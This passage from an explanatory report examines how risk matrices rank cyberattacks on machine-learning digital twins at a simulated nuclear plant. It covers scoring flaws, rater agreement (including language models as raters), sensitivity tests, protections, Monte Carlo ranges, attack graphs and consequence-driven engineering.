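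Even the direction of the numbering can change the ranking. In most of the papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, a higher number meant a higher probability or a worse consequence, but in five of the 30 a lower number did. The table scores three possible outcomes of a drilling problem, which they took from an industry article, both ways on a six-level scale. It also gives the expected loss, based on a single assumed cost for each outcome.

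| Outcome | Probability | Assumed cost | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20, first | 2 × 3 = 6, second |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15, second | 4 × 2 = 8, third |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12, third | 5 × 1 = 5, first |

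The more common numbering ranks the three outcomes in exactly the reverse order of their expected losses, but the less common one correctly ranks the blowout first.

Adding the ranks avoids this dependence on direction. If a and b are the ranks with 6 as the worst, the ranks with 1 as the worst are 7 − a and 7 − b, which add up to 14 − (a + b), so the order of the risks from worst to least is the same. In the drilling example, the loss of fluid comes first and the other two tie with either scale, which still puts the blowout below a smaller risk.

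Scores also don't reflect how far apart the levels are. In the same drilling matrix, going from consequence level 3 to level 4 raises the score by a third. The midpoints of those levels are $625,000 and $3 million, so the loss rises by 380 percent, which is 11.4 times the percentage increase in the score. Thomas and colleagues call this ratio the lie factor, a term they borrow from work on misleading charts. They calculated it for nine published matrices, and the worst had an average of 5,935 on its probability axis.

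### Where the levels begin

Thomas and colleagues then kept the drilling outcomes the same and moved the boundaries between levels. They left the first probability boundary at 1 percent and made each later boundary a fixed multiple of the one before. The scores below follow from their method. Level 6 is the worst, and the consequence levels are unchanged.

| Multiple | Boundaries (percent) | Loss of drilling fluid | Well-control problem | Blowout |
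|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 1, 2.15, 4.6, 9.9, 21.4 | 24 | **25** | 24 |
| 2.20 | 1, 2.20, 4.8, 10.6, 23.4 | **24** | 20 | **24** |
| 2.25 | 1, 2.25, 5.1, 11.4, 25.6 | **24** | 20 | 18 |

With a multiple of 2.15, the well-control problem ranks first because its 10 percent probability is just above the 9.9 percent boundary. With 2.20, it drops to last. With 2.25, the blowout also falls a level and takes last place. An engineer would have no reason to prefer 2.20 to 2.25, yet the choice decides which hazard the company deals with first.

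The example is somewhat extreme because two of the three probabilities lie close to a boundary. Attack ratings can also be borderline, like the one Dantas and colleagues gave the headlamp attack. A team can check how much its own ranking depends on where the boundaries are set by shifting each one slightly and seeing which attacks change rank.

### The case for keeping matrices

The best defense of the matrix is that it is meant to sort attacks and prompt discussion, while its critics judge it as a measuring instrument. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes it as a screening tool that helps a team decide which issues to treat first and which need no further attention for now. A screening tool doesn't have to order every pair of attacks. If red means "act", green means "set aside" and yellow means "look more closely", weak consistency is nearly all it needs. Reversals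 involving yellow do limited harm because someone examines those attacks again.

Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who defends matrices, says that the discussion in a workshop is sometimes more useful than the resulting rating. The grid keeps participants on the subject and gives them a common set of questions. In a later reply to the critics, Talbot argues that they test badly designed matrices in isolation from the information that people feed into them. He accepts most of their findings about matrices tested this way, and points out that Cox urged caution but did not call for matrices to be abandoned. Even Thomas and colleagues, who want the oil industry to stop using matrices, concede in a footnote that using one may be better than doing nothing.

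A well-designed grid can also limit the size of its ranking errors. Suppose each level on both axes covers a tenfold range, no category is open-ended, and the team ranks cells by the sum of their level numbers. Each cell then covers a hundredfold range of risk, and going up one level on either axis multiplies both ends of that range by ten. A risk can still rank below a smaller one, but only if it is at most ten times as large. That is good enough for a first sort of attacks whose risks differ by factors of thousands. Axes divided into equal parts from zero have no such limit, because a cell in the bottom row can contain risks arbitrarily close to zero.

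In a passage that Wolters Kluwer reproduces, Cox answers the screening defense by saying that a matrix can screen usefully if likelihood and impact tend to rise together, but can be worse than useless if one tends to fall as the other rises. A plant that sets aside attacks rated green without checking them is therefore relying on likelihood and impact tending to rise together.

The claim that matrices are worth using because they prompt discussion is harder to assess. Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, but that doesn't show that matrices lead to worse decisions than the realistic alternative, which in many plants is an unstructured argument. However, a table with written reasons for each rating would prompt most of the same questions without implying a ranking.

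### How people read matrices

Defenders also say that matrices communicate well. Practitioners raised this objection when Bratvold presented the oil-industry findings in 2013, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested this claim in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), using two randomized experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw one or two flood risks, either in a matrix or in a short paragraph, and answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks.

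In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers, and those who read the paragraph averaged 7.21, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger toward the top right did slightly better, averaging 7.75.

Changing the labels had a much larger effect. Each level stood for a likelihood or impact five times as great as the level below. In the second experiment, some participants saw the levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.61 with the first set of labels and 10.39 with the second. The second set also helped participants who read text, so the gain came from showing the true spacing rather than from the grid.

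These experiments may understate the matrix's usefulness, since a paragraph describing 18 attacks would be much harder to follow than one describing two. They also tested comprehension, mostly among people with no experience of matrices, rather than the decisions of a plant's security team. Still, they give little support to the idea that a standard matrix lets readers see the size of a risk at a glance.

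The labeling advice is useful only where a team knows how far apart the categories are. A plant can number financial losses that way, because $10 million is ten times $1 million. But nobody knows whether a "high feasibility" attack is five times as likely to succeed as a "medium" one or only slightly more likely, so the label 25 would present a guess as a measurement.

In further studies by the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind these experiments, people preferred to move a risk across a color boundary, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The group recommends leaving color out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. A security team using a colored matrix might spend money on turning a red attack yellow when the same money would remove more risk from an attack that stays red.

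### Which criticisms survive

The criticism of arithmetic on ranks still fully applies, but teams can easily avoid the problem. They can use a lookup table and treat its entries as labels, or multiply only when they have real probabilities and losses. Any grid with few cells will still compress ranges and produce ties, and bounded levels with known spacing can only reduce these effects. The ranking also still depends on where the boundaries are set, though a team that tests several sets of boundaries will at least know which parts of its ranking stay the same.

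Whether a ranking counts as reversed depends partly on what the owner values. Cox's conditions all assume that expected loss is the true measure of risk. Under them, every low-likelihood attack in a three-by-three grid is green, however severe, because a small enough probability makes any expected loss small. A nuclear operator may deliberately rank a rare disaster higher than its expected loss would place it. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because an operator who would pay more to avoid a 1% chance of losing the plant than to avoid a certain loss of 1% of its value isn't ranking by expected loss. The operator should state this priority and color the grid to match, since readers otherwise can't tell it from an error.

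Another criticism applies to any ranking by risk, with or without a matrix. Ball and Watt, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, point out that the best use of resources depends on much more than likelihood and consequence. Suppose one attack has an expected loss of $100,000 a year and a $200,000 repair would halve it, while another has an expected loss of $60,000 a year and a $5,000 repair would eliminate it. The second repair should come first, although the first attack is the larger risk. A ranking table therefore needs separate columns for the cost and effect of each repair.

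For most attacks on machine learning, there is no known probability or loss to compare a ranking with, so the formal argument can't prove the ranking wrong. Spirito and Lamb's "medium" likelihood is only relative and doesn't correspond to the middle third of a numerical scale. Their matrix therefore can't be refuted numerically, but there is also no guarantee that its red attacks are larger risks than its yellow ones. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) combines a redesigned matrix with a method for evaluating the warnings it produces, which weather forecasters can regularly check against what happened. A plant that has never recorded an attack on its digital twins has no such outcomes, so it should use the colors to decide what to examine next, not how to divide its budget.

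## Testing a ranking, updating it and choosing a quantitative method

Without a record of attacks, a plant can't check whether its risk matrix predicts them. A reviewer can still check whether other people would produce the same ranking from the same information, and whether the ranking stays much the same after a small change in one rating. If a ranking fails these tests, that is a good reason not to base a budget on it. A ranking that passes could still be wrong, because a whole team can share a mistake.

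### Rating the attacks blind

The reviewer gives several people the system description, the attacker profile, the list of attacks and the written scales, but not the original ratings. Each person rates every attack alone. They compare answers only after everyone has finished, because the first or most senior person to speak in a meeting can sway the rest.

A simple count of matching answers overstates agreement, because people sometimes match by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

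*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two people rate the likelihood of 18 attacks and agree on 12, or 67 percent. If each uses low, medium and high equally often, they would agree on a third of the attacks by chance. Kappa is then (0.67 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

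Basic kappa counts a two-level disagreement the same as a one-level disagreement, so the reviewer should also list the attacks that one person rated low and another rated high, and ask both for their reasons. The two raters may have had different attacks in mind, for example because one assumed an insider and the other an outsider. The team can fix that by rewriting the system description and rating again.

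Repeating the exercise with the same people some months later tests whether the ranking is repeatable. AlHarmali, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber Risk Assessment for Cyber-Physical Systems*, call an assessment repeatable if a later assessment is consistent with earlier ones, and reproducible if different experts get the same results from the same data. They reviewed 28 published methods for assessing systems that combine computers with physical equipment, and concluded that the methods had limited effectiveness.

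### How consistently people rate cyber risk

In *On inter-Rater reliability of information security experts* (2017), 20 security experts rated how much protection the radio traffic between drones and the ground needed in 45 scenarios. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14 to 0.20, and adding experts beyond ten didn't make the panel more reliable. Fourteen of the 20 leaned toward one particular rating, and the other six agreed with each other more. The paper recommends trying a panel on toy problems first to find the members who agree. This is a sensible way to catch careless raters, but the members who agree may share the same error.

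The results look much better in *Assessing Information Security Risks using Pairwise Weighting* (Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg, 2017). Ten researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency rated the probability and severity of 105 possible incidents by marking points on a line. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.861 for probability and 0.908 for severity.

Alpha describes the panel's combined score, however, so it rises with the number of raters. In its standardized form:

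*alpha = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between two of them. Solving for r with ten raters gives about 0.38 for probability and 0.50 for severity. The average of the ten raters' scores was fairly stable, but one rater's scores were a poor guide to another's. The incidents were also chosen to cover the whole matrix, which makes agreement easier than it would be for 18 similar attacks on one plant.

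Karlzén and colleagues found that comparing incidents in pairs worked less well than rating them one at a time, although they had hoped it would work better. Alpha fell to 0.805 for probability and 0.415 for severity, and the task took 16 minutes longer. Each person compared an incident only with the next one on the list, so an early error could carry through to later scores. Comparing every pair would avoid this, but 18 attacks would need 153 comparisons on each axis.

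People also rate the same weakness differently at different times. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 users of CVSS, a common system that converts eight judgments about a software weakness into a severity score from 0 to 10. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same weaknesses again, and 68 percent of that group changed a severity rating. Each person scored only about four weaknesses, so if a single change was enough to count, the figure would be consistent with roughly one rating in four changing.

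The inconsistencies had more to do with the scoring system than with the users' experience or knowledge. For example, users disagreed about whether an attack comes from a distant network or an adjacent one. Thirty percent of them had never read the documentation. A team with poor agreement should rewrite its definitions before looking for better raters.

### Language models as raters

Language models can rate a long list of attacks in minutes, which makes them attractive to a plant that can't assemble ten experts. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) gave 50 professionals and five models from 2025 the same 18 descriptions of a partner company's security practices. Both groups rated the risk from 0 to 10, and each model did so five times.

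The professionals' average rating was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94, but the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.81, so the models put the scenarios in a similar order. If a team divided the scale into equal thirds, the professionals' average would be medium and the models' would be low. A matrix that mixed ratings from people and models would therefore tend to place the scenarios rated by models lower.

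Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but nobody knew the correct ratings. Most of the descriptions were of good practice, such as tested antivirus software on every device, so a low rating may be fair for them. The professionals also disagreed widely, with an average standard deviation of 2.44 points. Senior staff and specialists gave higher ratings (3.87) than everyone else (3.12).

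The models also differed. DeepSeek V3.1's ratings averaged 1.50 and ChatGPT 5's averaged 2.92, so switching from the first to the second would almost double a plant's average risk rating even if nothing in the plant had changed. A team should use one model version for the whole list and rate everything again when it changes versions.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapts the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's reasoning and then revise. Its experts were copies of one language model with five different professional backgrounds. To test the panels on questions with known answers, Lorenz and Fritz had them estimate, in a single round, how often various AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with one result hidden at a time. Estimates from the GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 panels had a correlation of 0.91 to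 0.98 with the true results and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

This accuracy depended heavily on recognizing the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks. A plant's own digital twin has no published reputation that a model could use, so estimates about attacks on it would probably be less accurate.

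*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares models' and human experts' probability estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses. The models' estimates were within 6 percent of the experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. The experts' estimates of risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks that the attacker's AI could do, while the models' estimates rose and fell. Small reversals like these matter more for a ranking than for a total. The experts' estimates may have been smoother partly because the experts saw all the tasks at once.

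Models are most useful for repeating ratings with little effort. A team can have the same model rate the list of attacks every month, then have people review any attack whose rating changes.

### Moving one rating at a time

Raters often differ by one level, so a reviewer should test how a one-level change would affect the ranking. The reviewer moves each rating up and down one level, one rating at a time, and counts how often the order changes.

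The table applies this to the AutoML version of the 2023 nuclear study. It uses the bicycle grid's colors, rates data attacks by their consequences for the plant, and keeps the study's medium impact rating for model attacks.

| Attack class | Likelihood | Impact | Color | One-level shifts that cause a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time data** | High | Medium | Red | 2 of 3 |
| **Training data** | Medium | Medium | Yellow | 4 of 4 |
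| **Model** | Low | Medium | Green | 2 of 3 |

Of the ten possible shifts, eight make two classes tie and none puts a lower class above a higher one. Reversing the order of the two data attacks takes two shifts, such as lowering the likelihood of the higher-ranked one and raising that of the other. Unless the plant has two separate reasons to change the ratings, it can be fairly confident that training-data attacks should not rank above real-time-data attacks, though it can't be confident that there is a gap between them.

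The reviewer should also split and merge the attack classes to see whether any attack changes color, which would mean its rank depends partly on how the team grouped the list. Merging can hide an easy path, as the single rating for training-data attacks hid a weak login in the nuclear study. Splitting can also hide a risk. Suppose "medium" starts at a 5 percent chance per year and a class consists of four independent paths with a 2 percent chance each. Each path rates low, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8 percent, so the class rates medium.

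To check the impact axis, the reviewer reads the reason for each rating and marks whether it concerns model error, a physical effect or a loss. This check would have revealed the mixed criteria in the September 2023 matrices.

Both checks need written reasons, so the team should keep a record behind each cell. For the September ratings, it might look like this:

| Attack class | Evidence | Confidence | What would change the rating |
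|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time data** | Test on a simulated plant with one false valve position | Medium | Finding that an attacker can't stay connected after an outage |
| **Training data** | Test on a simulated plant with one altered variable; errors measured for both forecasters | Medium | A different retraining schedule, or proof that data checks catch the change |
| **Model** | One measurement, on a fault detector | Low | Tests of altered weights on each twin |

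### When to rate again

A rating describes a particular system, attacker and date. These events should prompt a new one:

| Event | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Retraining, or a new model | Impact, because the error figures came from the old weights |
| New network access, such as a supplier's remote connection | Likelihood of every attack that can use the connection |
| A published attack method | Likelihood, because copying takes less skill than inventing |
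| Cheaper attacker tools, including AI agents | Likelihood of attacks that skill and time had limited |
| New software, equipment or supplier | Either axis |
| Control over equipment for a model that used to advise operators | Impact |
| A new protection | Likelihood of the attack it blocks and of the alternatives |
| An incident at the plant or a similar one | The evidence behind both ratings |

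Retraining is easy to overlook because engineers think of it as maintenance. Retraining the AutoML forecaster on new data could produce a different type of neural network, and nobody would have tested how that network responds to an attack.

Small differences in software can also change a rating. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* describes tests on two cars that had the same route from the entertainment system to the door controls. In one car, the component on that route had an outdated software library, and the attack got a risk level of 3. In the other, the component had a newer library but an exposed maintenance port, and the attack got a 4. A manufacturer would have to rate the attack again after updating the first car's library or adding a port.

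AlHarmali and colleagues recommend using machine learning to update risk assessments from incidents as they happen. This would shorten the delay between an incident and the updated rating, but the software would learn from data that an attacker might alter. A plant should have a person review the incident data before it changes the matrix, and put an expiry date on each rating in case nobody notices an event that should trigger an update.

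### Which axis each protection moves

Yockey recommended protections for the attacks marked red in the May 2023 matrices, and Spirito and Lamb published a longer list in September. Neither list shows how a protection would change the matrix. In the table below, likelihood means the chance that an attempt succeeds.

| Protection | Attack it addresses | Axis it moves | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
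| Login limits and multi-factor authentication | Training data | Likelihood | No other easy way into the database |
| Checks on data before retraining | Training data | Likelihood | The false data look unusual |
| Alerts for unexpected database changes | Training data | Likelihood | Someone acts before the next retraining |
| Firewall and inspection of controller traffic | Real-time data | Likelihood | The equipment blocks false messages as well as reporting them |
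| Encryption of controller traffic | Real-time data | Likelihood | The system also verifies who sent each message |
| Training on examples of deceptive inputs | Real-time data (evasion) | Likelihood | The attack resembles the examples |
| Encryption of model files | Model | Likelihood | The attacker can't get the key |
| Offline backups | Training data and model | Impact | The backup predates the attack |
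| Monitoring of model outputs | All three | Impact | Someone can respond in time |

Offline backups mainly speed up recovery, which lowers an attack's impact. Spirito and Lamb describe them as a way to prevent unauthorized changes, but they protect only the offline copy, so an attacker can still alter the copy in use.

They also recommend three techniques against attacks that extract private information, including adding noise to a model's answers. These may be worthwhile, but they wouldn't change any attack's position on the study's matrices, which don't include privacy attacks.

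Yockey left testing the protections to future work, so it is unknown how much each one would change an attack's ranking. *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems* addresses its recommendations to designers, operators and regulators. A designer can choose controllers that verify messages, but an operator may have to wait years to replace the ones already installed.

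A protection can also greatly reduce risk without changing any color in the matrix. If "medium" runs from 10 to 50 percent, cutting an attack's chance of success from 45 to 15 percent removes two-thirds of the risk but leaves the attack in the same cell. A team needs numerical estimates to see that benefit.

### Ranges and simulation

Krisper recommends replacing levels with ranges. For each attack, the team gives low and high estimates of how many times a year the attack will succeed and how much each success will cost. With a 90 percent range, the team thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the low estimate and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one.

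A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random frequency and a random loss from the ranges, multiplies them to get a yearly risk, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how large the risk could be and how often one attack ranks above another.

The computer also needs a shape for each range. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Values can't be negative, and a few are much larger than the rest. For a 90 percent range:

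*median = √(low × high)*

*σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29*

*average = median × e^(σ²/2)*

Here σ measures the spread. The table compares two invented attacks whose frequencies and losses vary independently.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per year, 90% range | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Loss per attack, 90% range | $1 million to $10 million | $2 million to $50 million |
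| Median yearly risk | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Average yearly risk (expected loss) | $82,000 | $430,000 |
| Yearly chance of an attack costing over $1 million | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Yearly chance of an attack costing over $10 million | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Yearly chance of an attack costing over $50 million | Under 0.001% | 0.13% |

B's yearly risk exceeds A's in only about 64 percent of draws, but B's expected loss is about five times as high because its risk is enormous in some of those draws. A risk matrix could easily give both the same score, since A has the higher median frequency (0.016 against 0.010) and might land one row higher, while B has the higher median loss and might land one column further right.

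The last three rows of the table are points on a loss-exceedance curve, which shows the yearly chance of losing more than a given amount of money. The two attacks are about equally likely to cause a loss above $1 million, but B is about 13 times as likely as A to cause one above $10 million. An owner can draw a second curve for the losses it will accept. If it will accept a 0.5 percent yearly chance of losing over $10 million to any one attack, only A is acceptable.

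### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody has counted successful attacks on digital twins, so the ends of these ranges are guesses. A simulation turns the guesses into dollar figures and smooth curves, which managers may trust more than a rating of "medium".

In the example, if the team lowers the top of B's frequency range from 0.1 to 0.02, B's expected loss falls from $430,000 to about $109,000, and A ranks above B in 53 percent of draws. The shape of B's frequency distribution also matters. Only 5 percent of B's frequencies lie above 0.1, but they supply about 40 percent of its average frequency, so much of B's expected loss comes from frequencies above the range the team estimated.

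People and models also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In the tests by Lorenz and Fritz, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz had asked for plausible ranges, not 90 percent ranges, but a team that entered such ranges into a simulation as 90 percent ranges would understate its uncertainty.

Supporters of ranges reply that a matrix contains the same guesses in a form that nobody can check. An analyst who rates B's likelihood "low" has also estimated its frequency, but colleagues cannot tell whether that estimate is closer to 0.1 or 0.001. If the analyst gives a range instead, a colleague can dispute the top figure, and the team can see that this figure decides the ranking and deserves more research.

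The reply is persuasive as long as the team reports how the ranking changes when the ranges change. The team should also test its estimators on questions with known answers, such as how long past outages lasted, and widen their ranges if fewer than nine in ten contain the correct answer. The objection applies fully to a single expected loss reported without the range or the sensitivity test.

Krisper notes that neither approach can easily reveal a missing factor, so a simulation that omits evasion attacks is no more likely than a matrix to show that they are missing. Correlations between inputs can also make either approach misleading. If the logarithms of B's frequency and loss had a correlation of −0.5, so that high frequencies tended to go with low losses, its expected loss would be about $217,000, half the original figure.

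Good estimates can take a lot of time and many experts. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and NUREG-1150, a US risk assessment of five nuclear plants, used several hundred experts over several years. Lorenz and Fritz propose language models as a panel that takes less time and effort and that a team can consult again when an assumption changes. In one comparison, they traced a difference between the models' and human experts' answers to an ambiguous question, rewrote it and ran the panel again, which would rarely be practical with people.

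### Attack graphs

An attack graph is useful when the main difficulty is finding attack paths. It shows conditions, such as "can change the training database", linked by the steps that lead from one to another. Software builds the graph from a description of the network and a set of rules.

Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, a standard tool for building attack graphs, to machine-learning systems. They added 15 kinds of asset, from the raw data store to the software that monitors a model's performance, along with 11 kinds of access and several levels of knowledge that an attacker might have. A graph can then trace an attack from the training data to the model's decisions.

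A team can also attach probabilities to the graph. Suppose an attacker has two independent ways into a training database, one with a 30 percent chance of working and the other with a 10 percent chance. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37 percent. If false data then have a 50 percent chance of reaching a retrained model unnoticed, the attack succeeds 0.37 × 0.5 = 18.5 percent of the time.

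| Change | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5% |
| Stronger login: first way in falls from 30% to 5% | 7.3% |
| Better data checks: chance of going unnoticed falls from 50% to 10% | 3.7% |
| Both | 1.5% |

The data checks help more because both attack paths depend on the false data going unnoticed. A matrix with one entry per path wouldn't show that the paths share this step. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is false if, for example, one stolen password lets an attacker complete several of them.

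The graph is only as good as the inventory it is built from. If a remote connection isn't recorded, the graph omits every path that uses it. Severity scores still require judgment. Bitton and colleagues had security experts weight the attributes of attacks using the analytic hierarchy process, which is based on pairwise comparisons. Karlzén and colleagues used a simplified form of this method in their pairwise test, and their results are a reason to check how well such experts agree.

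### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, where Spirito works, developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, a method that sets likelihood aside and assumes that a determined attacker with enough resources will eventually get in. The team begins by choosing the few events that would harm the organization most. It then maps the equipment, software, people and suppliers that each event depends on, works out how an attacker could use them to cause it, and changes the system so that the event can't happen or does much less damage.

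Overheated fuel would be one such event at the simulated nuclear plant. According to Spirito and Lamb, a wrong forecast alone couldn't cause it, so the team would concentrate on the safety systems. For example, it could give the shutdown system its own sensors and no network connection to the digital twins. This protects the fuel whether the false forecast came from training data, live data or an altered model, so the order of the three classes hardly matters.

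The method needs detailed engineering knowledge but no attack frequencies, so it suits a plant that has no data on them. The team still judges likelihood when it decides which events are credible enough to consider. The method is also a poor guide to smaller losses. An attack that causes a two-day shutdown every few years might be left off the list, although it could cost more over the plant's life than the owner spends on security.

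### Choosing a method

A matrix suits an early review, when a team has a dozen or so attacks, little data and an afternoon to decide which ones to study further. It also suits a group that includes managers and operators with no statistical training. *Cyber threat*, an interview study of practitioners, found little use of quantitative methods in practice, and non-experts consider these methods harder to carry out and understand. An automated scoring tool such as FRAME can help with a longer list if someone checks its formulas.

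Ranges and simulation are worth the effort when the choice is about money and the owner can estimate losses reasonably well. Outages are a good example because the owner knows what the plant earns per day. If plausible changes to the ranges keep reversing the order of two attacks, the team should collect more evidence or choose a protection that works against both.

An attack graph suits a large network that changes often and where people can't keep track of every path, provided the operator maintains an accurate inventory. For a small plant with one database and one controller network, a whiteboard drawing may work just as well.

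When an outcome would be unacceptable at almost any probability, a team should start from the consequences. A nuclear operator could do this for fuel damage, use simulation to estimate the cost of ordinary shutdowns, and keep a matrix for sorting new attacks as researchers publish them.
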